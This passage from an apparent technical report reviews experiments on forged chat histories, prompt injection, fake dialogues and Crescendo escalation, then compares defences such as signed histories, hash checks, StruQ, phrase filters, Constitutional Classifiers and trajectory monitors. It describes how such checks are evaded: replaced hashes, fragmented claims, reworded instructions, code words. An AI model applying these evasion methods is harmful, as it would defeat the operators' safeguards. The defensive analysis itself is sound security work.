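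GLM's results seem to fit this. Of the 28 turns in which it adopted a claim from its own forged reply, 24 were about the longest straight line over water, probably the most obscure fact of the ten. But memory can't explain the differences between routes, because the claims were the same in all of them. Gemini can correctly answer 1 + 1, yet it adopted the false answer in 77% of turns when that answer came from a retrieved source.

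Forged statements can also fail when the model has no memory to check them against. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item and allowed it to abstain. The model adopted a false code from a tool result in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. It adopted a false code from an earlier assistant message in none of 22 usable trials, and in none of 24 in the repeat. It abstained even when the assistant message gave the right code.

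The task may have encouraged this caution. The user had told the model to retrieve a particular record before answering, and in the assistant-message trials that record was about a different item. Without a supporting record, the assistant message was poor evidence, whoever wrote it. Still, the result shows that a model won't always believe its own past statements, even when it knows nothing that contradicts them.

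#### Three true replies against one false one

The model's three earlier answers, all true, also stayed in the history and made the forged reply less plausible. The user had just asked how confident the model was, but the forged reply restated the subject instead of answering. The user's next message then said that the model had made the false claim in its first response, where it had said the opposite. The Context Compliance Attack did not have these problems, because its forged reply was the only one in the history.

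Giovanny and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a relative of the Mini model, using a history of only two turns that contained the false claim. They measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For 1 + 1, this probability fell from almost 100% to about 44%, and the model answered "1". It kept the right answer for the other four claims in this test. GPT-5.4 Mini never accepted the arithmetic claim in the full sessions. The longer true history may have protected it, but the model and the form of the question also differed.

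*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) also found that a false belief in groups of AI agents depended more on repetition than on any one message. It examined 220 cases in which agents arranging a meeting had accepted a false claim that someone was travelling all week. When asked again with the full conversation, the agents gave the false answer 58% of the time. Removing the most important message lowered this only to 50%, but removing the repeated claims lowered it to 2%.

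In their November 2026 follow-up, *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, Giovanny and colleagues split a false claim into fragments that supported one another. Gemini's adoption rate was 19.5% with three fragments, 30.0% with six and 34.1% with ten. An attacker who can edit the message list can forge as many replies as they like, so a test with one forged reply among three genuine ones probably understates the danger.

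#### The question repeated the claim

The own-reply route combined a forged reply with a user message that repeated the false claim. The follow-up helps separate their effects because, in some sessions, a hash check restored the genuine reply before the model could read the forged one. In those sessions, GLM adopted the claim in 2.7% of turns, compared with 2.5% in the original experiment. When the researchers also made the user's question neutral, the rate was 2.2%.

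These rates are so close that GLM's 2.5% looks like a background error rate, from the model or the judge. In the follow-up, two people checked 440 of the judge's labels and disagreed with 2.7% and 5.0% of them. GLM may have been unsure about the longest line over water, with or without a forgery. That weakens the apparent support for the memory explanation.

However, none of the sessions combined a forged reply with a neutral question, which would have measured history injection by itself. The loaded question might have helped the forgery by drawing attention to it, or hurt it by leading the model to check a claim that was plainly wrong.

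The wording of the other routes had a large effect on the results. When the researchers rewrote the instruction to present the claim as an accepted fact, without the override formatting, Gemini's adoption rate fell from 94.0% to 48.6%. The retrieved source and the cited paper also differed in their accompanying requests as well as their origin. The first came with a request to answer strictly from the "verified" data, and the second with a request to say how confident the model was in its revised answer.

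The retrieved source and the instruction were also imitations typed into the prompt. In this report's terms, the instruction was close to a direct prompt injection. The instruction and the history injection asked the model for different things in different words, so the Gemini results in the table (94.0% for direct injection and 0.1% for history injection) don't show that direct injection works better. Kaya and colleagues gave website chatbots the same instruction under different labels and found that it usually worked better as a forged assistant message than as a user message.

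#### Believing a claim and playing along

The instruction described the session as a hypothetical exercise in which accuracy no longer mattered. A model that follows it may not have accepted the false statement, and many users would want the model to follow it. Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish compliance from belief. Excluding the instruction route lowers the overall adoption rate from 37.9% to 23.8% for Gemini and from 23.2% to 8.0% for GLM.

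Forged agreement is also meant to make the model comply. It changes what the model seems to have decided, and the model has no fact to check it against. The taste questions in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* are an intermediate case. Claude Opus 4.5 usually kept the forged preference, and when it returned to its own, it seldom noticed the forgery. The models in the five-route experiment may likewise have rejected the false claim without suspecting that someone had rewritten their reply.

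The forged reply probably failed because the models had already learned most of the facts and their own true answers were still in the context. The ranking of the other four routes seems to depend heavily on wording. These results don't contradict the success of forged agreement, which concerns a decision that the model has no independent way to check.

### What a cleaner experiment would hold fixed

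In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) controlled the wording more tightly. They gave four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, multiple-choice questions with a claim supporting one wrong answer, and varied the source of the claim. The models followed credible outside sources far more often than the user's own opinion, which supports part of the order that Giovanny and colleagues found. But when the user only reported that a tool had returned the wrong answer, most models followed it nearly as often as a real tool result, so the claim's apparent source mattered more than the channel that delivered it.

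Bronder's last test suggests the same. The user announced two records, and both arrived in the final user message, one as a tool result and the other as plain text with the same fields. Claude Opus 5 adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the plain text. The large advantage of tool results over assistant messages in the earlier tests therefore doesn't show that the tool label makes the model more likely to adopt a statement. Bronder didn't include an assistant message in this comparison, though it would have been the most useful addition for understanding history injection.

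A test of history injection would need to change only the label and keep the claim's wording, its position and the user's final question the same. It would also need a version without the false claim, to measure how often the model makes mistakes anyway, and the same number of earlier replies for and against the claim in every condition. Testing many claims would be more informative than testing a few claims many times. The claims should range from common knowledge to invented details, with some harmless requests to test compliance separately. The conditions should run at the same time, because Bronder's tool-result rate halved within four days.

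In the shop, the false claim could be that customers have 60 days to return a jacket. The model can't have learned the shop's real policy in training. The same sentence could appear as an earlier assistant reply, a user message or a tool result, followed each time by a plain question about how long customers have.

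## Which defences work against which attack

A shop that wants to protect its discount code can check whether the conversation history has changed, where each piece of text came from, whether a message reads like an attack, or what the chatbot's reply gives away. Each check misses some attacks because what it inspects still looks normal.

### Protecting the record of the conversation

Suppose the shop's chatbot stores its chat history in the customer's browser. A customer adds a forged message in which the chatbot offers to display the staff code, then replies "yes please". The shop can stop this in three ways.

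The simplest defence against chat-history injection is to keep the history on the server. The browser then sends only a conversation number and the new message, "yes please". The server adds that message to its own record, which contains a chat about delivery times, so the model never receives the offer that the attacker forged in the assistant's name. Russinovich and Salem recommend this defence against the Context Compliance Attack but warn that storing every user's chats could be expensive.

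They consider signatures easier to scale. In one version, the server sends each reply to the browser together with a code:

s_t = MAC(K, c, H_t).

After each turn, the server calculates a message authentication code from the history, the conversation's number and a secret key that stays on the server. This is a standard function whose result nobody can calculate without the key. The browser returns the history and the code with the next question, and the server recalculates the code. A forged offer changes the history, so the codes no longer match and the server rejects the request. The code has to cover the whole history, because if the server signed each message separately, a customer could build a false conversation out of genuine messages.

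The third way is to leave the text in the browser but store a hash of it on the server. The hash stays the same short length however long the chat gets, and the server can use it to check that the history it receives is the latest version. With only a signature, a customer who gets a refusal could send back the signed history from before the refusal, much as Crescendo's automated version backs up. The server would accept that history because the signature is genuine, but checking it against a stored hash would expose the missing turn.

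All of this assumes the attacker doesn't control the server. Anyone who downloads a model's weights also controls the software around it, so Russinovich and Salem suggest building the signature check into the model itself. They didn't test any of these proposals, and someone who can retrain a model could probably remove the check.

### Tests of the hash check

Giovanny and colleagues tested a stored-hash check in part of their five-route experiment, using Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and the false claims about 1 + 1 and Kyoto. The check detected all 20 histories with a rewritten reply and restored the original. It flagged none of the 40 sessions in which the claim appeared in the prompt, as either a retrieved source or an instruction, and the model adopted the claim in all 40.

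They acknowledge that the first result was expected, because the same program rewrote the history and checked it. Even without the check, the forged reply hardly ever worked on these two claims, with adoption rates of 0% and 0.9%. The test therefore shows that the mechanism runs correctly but can't show that it protects anyone.

The 40 passes need explaining too, because those routes also replaced the model's fourth reply, though with a true statement. A hash check flags any changed reply, whether the new text is true or false, so the test must have left those replies unchanged or hashed them after the replacement.

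Their November 2026 comparison is much larger, with 3,249 sessions and eight types of defence. Three verify the stored history with hashes, signatures or a ledger that nobody can rewrite. Four are older defences against prompt injection, and the last is a group of filters for instructions.

In the main audit, Giovanny and colleagues found that the hash check caught 126 of 126 rewritten histories on each of two models. It raised no alarms in 600 sessions with intact histories. Half of the rewritten replies were true statements, and the check flagged those too. When the attacker also replaced the stored hash, the check caught none of 20 attacks, so the hash needs a secret key or storage the attacker can't reach.

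A hash check avoids false alarms only if the application never edits its own history. It flags every change, including harmless ones, so it would have broken the workflows of the chatbot plugin's customers who rely on modifying messages.

Better evidence of protection comes from 35 cases of memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material in an agent's long-term memory. Giovanny and colleagues wrote these cases themselves, following a published method. The attack succeeded in 27 cases without a defence and in 13 with the hash check. In 14 cases, the attacker didn't change any stored history, so the check had nothing to detect.

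The defence also seemed to slow replies by about 12% on Gemini and 14% on GLM, which missed the researchers' target of less than 5%. But calculating a hash takes microseconds, and the typical delay was about half a second on Gemini and over three seconds on GLM, so something else must have caused most of the delay, perhaps variation in how fast the providers' servers responded.

### How much the coverage theorem proves

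Giovanny and colleagues also present a coverage theorem about what each kind of check can detect. They divide the model's input into the stored history, outside content such as retrieved documents, and the current prompt. They classify each attack by the part the attacker must be able to change for it to work. According to the theorem, a history check detects every attack on the stored history and no others.

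The proof is short:

1. The server stores h(H), the hash of the true history H.
2. An attack on the stored history replaces H with a different text H′, by definition.
3. Two different texts have different hashes, apart from collisions that nobody can find in practice, so h(H′) ≠ h(H).
4. The check compares the two hashes and raises an alarm.

This claim applies a standard property of hashes to attacks that all change the hashed text, and it does not depend on anything specific to language models. The theorem makes a similar claim for outside content, but only for fabrications that are visible in the record of where the content came from. The check inspects that record, so a poisoned document from an approved source passes.

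Giovanny and colleagues accept that their classification is complete by construction, and say the substance is in two further claims. The first, which they call informal, is that no filter outside the model can catch every malicious instruction without also flagging some legitimate ones. They imagine two prompts with different wording but the same effect on the model. A filter supposedly can't tell them apart without running the model, and running it would carry out the attack on the filter itself.

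This argument isn't convincing, because a filter can detect the difference in wording and doesn't need to distinguish two prompts that do the same thing. A better reason to believe the conclusion is that the text of an instruction doesn't show whether the sender is entitled to give it. "Show me the staff code" is a normal request from the shop's manager but an attack from a customer.

The second claim is that an attacker can split a falsehood into fragments that each pass every check. The theorem assumes that the fragments leave the hash intact, come with genuine records and don't look like instructions, so the checks' failure to detect them again follows from the assumptions. Whether such fragments persuade a model has to be tested by experiment, and on Gemini they sometimes did.

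The classification still helps identify what a check can't do. For instance, a history check doesn't inspect a dialogue typed into the message box, because that dialogue counts as part of the current prompt.

### Providers still accept turns written by the caller

A website can protect its own chat history, but someone who calls a model's API directly can normally write the history themselves. In late 2026, Anthropic still allows this, as does OpenAI's *Model Spec*. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Messages API* explains that callers also supply the earlier turns when they use Claude through Amazon's cloud service. Google's models accepted assistant turns written by the caller in Kaya and colleagues' 2025 tests.

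Refusing such turns would break a lot of ordinary software. Besides supplying sample answers, developers rewrite earlier turns to shorten a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools. They may also have to delete a password or an injected instruction, in which case the developer guide in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* tells them to delete all the model's later reasoning too.

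Anthropic has nevertheless begun to check for edits to the chat history on its newest models. When Claude reasons before answering, the API returns the reasoning in an encrypted block, which the caller sends back with the next message. The API now returns an error if the system prompt, the tools or any earlier message has changed since the model produced the block. Anthropic's *Release notes* state that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 enforce this for every account. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

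The check is meant to prevent unauthorised distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. According to Anthropic's announcement *Preserved thinking*, a user could edit the part of a conversation that precedes an encrypted block and get Claude to print the reasoning inside it. The check therefore stops one attack that edits history, but that attack is used to extract the model's reasoning and does not involve forged consent.

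Validating the model's reasoning blocks gives little protection against a forged offer. The caller can leave the reasoning out, or choose a setting that makes the API discard blocks that fail the check and answer anyway. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, notes that replacing a whole conversation with a single summary never triggers the validation error. A provider could instead sign every reply its model generates and present unsigned replies to the model as quoted text, but developers who rely on sample answers might then get worse results.

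### Separating instructions from other text

When a fake conversation arrives in a user message or a tool result, the application has correctly labelled it as user or tool content, and the model has to treat it as such. Guo and colleagues found that training GPT-5-Mini on the instruction hierarchy raised its scores on tests of this.

Ye and colleagues question what such scores measure. A model might ignore a command in a web page because it identifies the page as outside text, or because the command resembles attacks it was trained on. Only identifying outside text would protect it from unfamiliar attacks. Ye and colleagues cite research in which human testers and attacks adapted to the target succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with near-perfect scores.

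Ye and colleagues' own tests on agents support this doubt. A fake user command hidden in a web page worked at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. When they added forged reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70% on all the models. The web page was labelled as tool output in both cases, so the models can't have resisted the plain command by reliably ignoring commands in tool results.

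#### Structured queries and role markers

StruQ, introduced by Chen, Piet and colleagues in 2024, changes both the input and the model. The application puts its own instruction in one section and outside text in another, and removes anything in the outside text that could be mistaken for a section marker. The developers also train the model to follow instructions only in the first section. Giovanny and colleagues cite StruQ's result that the success rate of completion attacks fell from 96% to 0%.

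A completion attack is a short fake chat history, like an exchange a student could add to an essay for an automated grader. StruQ suits programs that process documents, like this grader. It suits open chat less well, because the user's message is itself an instruction that the chatbot should usually follow.

Removing role markers without retraining the model is a weaker defence. Giovanny and colleagues' check for forged role labels caught all 60 forgeries and flagged none of 60 harmless items, but it is a fixed rule tested on the kind of forgery it was written for. Zhan and colleagues' tests suggest that the benefit would vary a lot between models. An attacker can also invent a format that the filter doesn't cover.

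#### Filters for suspicious wording

The four older defences in the November comparison flagged every session with the openly worded instruction, but only 10% of the sessions with a rewritten reply. They also flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. Giovanny and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the filters looking for phrases that also occur in ordinary conversation, such as "peer-reviewed" and "do not break character".

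These percentages are rough, because each defence was tested on only 20 harmless sessions. For the one that flagged half of them, the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Three of the four defences work by changing the prompt, for example by putting delimiters around outside text or repeating the user's task after it, and weren't designed to raise alarms. The false alarms therefore reflect the phrase matching more than how these defences perform in normal use.

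The comparison also recorded how often the model abandoned its real task. Giovanny and colleagues present this as confirmation that detection changes behaviour, but their figures don't support it:

| Attack | Defences | Attacks detected | Model abandoned its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten reply | History checks | 100% | 1.7–3.3% |
| Rewritten reply | Older defences | 10% | 1.7–5.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | History checks | 0% | 98.3–100% |
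| Instruction in the prompt | Older defences | 100% | 88.3–96.7% |

The results in the last column depend almost entirely on which attack was used. The rewritten reply failed even when the defence missed it. The instruction usually worked even when the defence flagged it, because flagging an attack doesn't stop it unless the application acts on the flag.

The filters for instructions did act. The bluntest refused to answer whenever it detected anything resembling an override. It cut adoption of the false claims to 2.4% of turns, but also blocked about a third of turns in ordinary sessions and every turn in sessions with harmless instructions. Two filters that were more selective cut adoption to 1.2% or less without blocking anything harmless in the test. One removed the wrapping that made text look like an official instruction and passed on the rest as data. The other refused only outside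 content that was presented as an instruction.

Giovanny and colleagues also tried the two selective filters on Gemini with the reworded instruction, which presented the claim as accepted fact. The model adopted the claim in 49.5% and 47.7% of turns, about as often as with no filter. The filters had worked by matching the attack's format, so they gave no protection once the format changed. The first filter uses StruQ's idea of separation without training the model, so its failure doesn't show that StruQ would fail.

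### Judging the whole exchange

A defence can also check what the model is about to say, regardless of how the attack arrived. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that block dangerous exchanges. Their training data comes from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which in this case covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output.

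*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that arrangement. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a longer harmless text, so that the input looked innocent, or get the model to answer in code words, so that the output made no sense without the question. Both methods tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack of this kind and to 49% under another.

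The newer design checks the reply in batches as the model writes it, together with the preceding conversation. This should help against both forged histories and escalation, because who wrote the earlier turns doesn't change how dangerous the reply is.

Anthropic paid outsiders to test each version by looking for a single method that would get the model to answer eight dangerous questions. A method counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would.

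| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Cost compared with first version | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

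The rate of serious vulnerabilities in the last system was about a quarter of the first system's, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally weak, a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time. Comparing the first system with the three newer ones combined lowers that to about 4%, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. With considerable effort and automated tools, experts outside the paid programme found ways to make the third system answer all the questions.

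Most of the saving comes from the probe, which reuses the model's internal activity and costs almost nothing to run. Anthropic puts the whole system's extra computing cost at about 1%. The probe gives each token a score z_t, and the training averages scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't block a reply. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, as it did for about 5.5% of real traffic, a larger classifier reads it too. The final score is

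z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Each training example has a single label, so when an attack escalates from an innocent opening, the opening is labelled harmful too. Ordinary training would therefore teach the probe to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error in proportion to exp(z_t/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that look harmless then contribute little to the loss, so the probe can rate the opening as safe and still flag the conversation later.

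Even so, Crescendo may be hard for this design to catch. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a small model's activity during a harmful reply looked harmless when the whole Crescendo conversation came before it. If the same thing happened in Claude, the probe would not flag the exchange, and it would never reach the larger classifier. Their probes were trained on single-turn answers, so Anthropic's may do better. The headline results combine everything the testers tried, without separate rates for Crescendo or forged histories.

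These classifiers also wouldn't protect a discount code, because it has nothing to do with weapons. The shop could block any reply that contains the code, but a customer might get the chatbot to spell it backwards. It would be safer to keep the code out of the system message and let ordinary software decide who qualifies, because the model can't reveal a code it never received, whichever attack the customer uses.

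#### Following the path of a conversation

A monitor might also notice an escalation attack before the harmful reply, from the way the conversation moves. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, turned each message into a point v_i in a space where similar texts lie close together, so that a conversation of N messages becomes a path. They then measured properties of the path such as its length,

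L = ‖v_2 − v_1‖ + ‖v_3 − v_2‖ + … + ‖v_N − v_(N−1)‖.

Researchers generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and trained simple classifiers to separate the successful attacks from the failures. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. But successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones used all eight, so the classifiers were mostly measuring conversation length.

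When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations with at least six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. About 30% of the conversations the classifiers flagged were successful attacks, compared with 22% of all conversations in the test. The classifiers detected some signal after only two turns, when an ordinary safety classifier did no better than chance.

Every conversation in the study was an attack, so the results don't show whether the method can tell an attacker from a customer with a lot of questions. Telling the two apart would matter more to a shop than predicting which attackers will succeed.

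#### Training the model on conversations

Developers can also train the model to handle whole conversations. Ackerman and Panickssery's training worked well against many-shot jailbreaking on a small model, while circuit breakers did little against Crescendo. Training examples probably need to resemble the attack in both its subject and how it develops over a conversation.

### Five attacks compared

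The ratings in the table are based on the evidence above and in earlier sections. Where nobody has tested a defence against an attack, the rating is inferred from what the defence inspects, and "probably" marks the less certain cases.

| Defence | Single-prompt injection | History edited through an API | Fake dialogue in one message | Forged turns in tool results | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
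| Server-held history, signatures or hashes | No effect | Strong, if the attacker can't reach the key or stored hash | No effect | No effect | No effect, except that a server record or stored hash exposes deleted refusals |
| Instruction-hierarchy training | Good against familiar wording, poor against adapted attacks | Poor, because the labels are false | Partial | Partial, and weak against forged reasoning | Probably some help if the system message forbids the final request |
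| Structured queries (StruQ) | Little in an open chat | No effect | Strong if the application treats the message as data | Probably strong | Little in an open chat |
| Removing role markers | No effect | No effect | Partial, depending on the model | Partial, depending on the model | No effect |
| Filters for suspicious wording | Familiar wording only | Poor | Familiar wording only | Familiar wording only | Probably poor |
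| Classifier for the whole exchange | Strong on the topics it covers | Probably strong on those topics | Probably strong on those topics | Probably strong on those topics | Probably good on those topics, with doubts about the probe |
| Trajectory monitoring | No effect | Probably poor | No effect | Probably poor | Weak so far, and untested on harmless chats |
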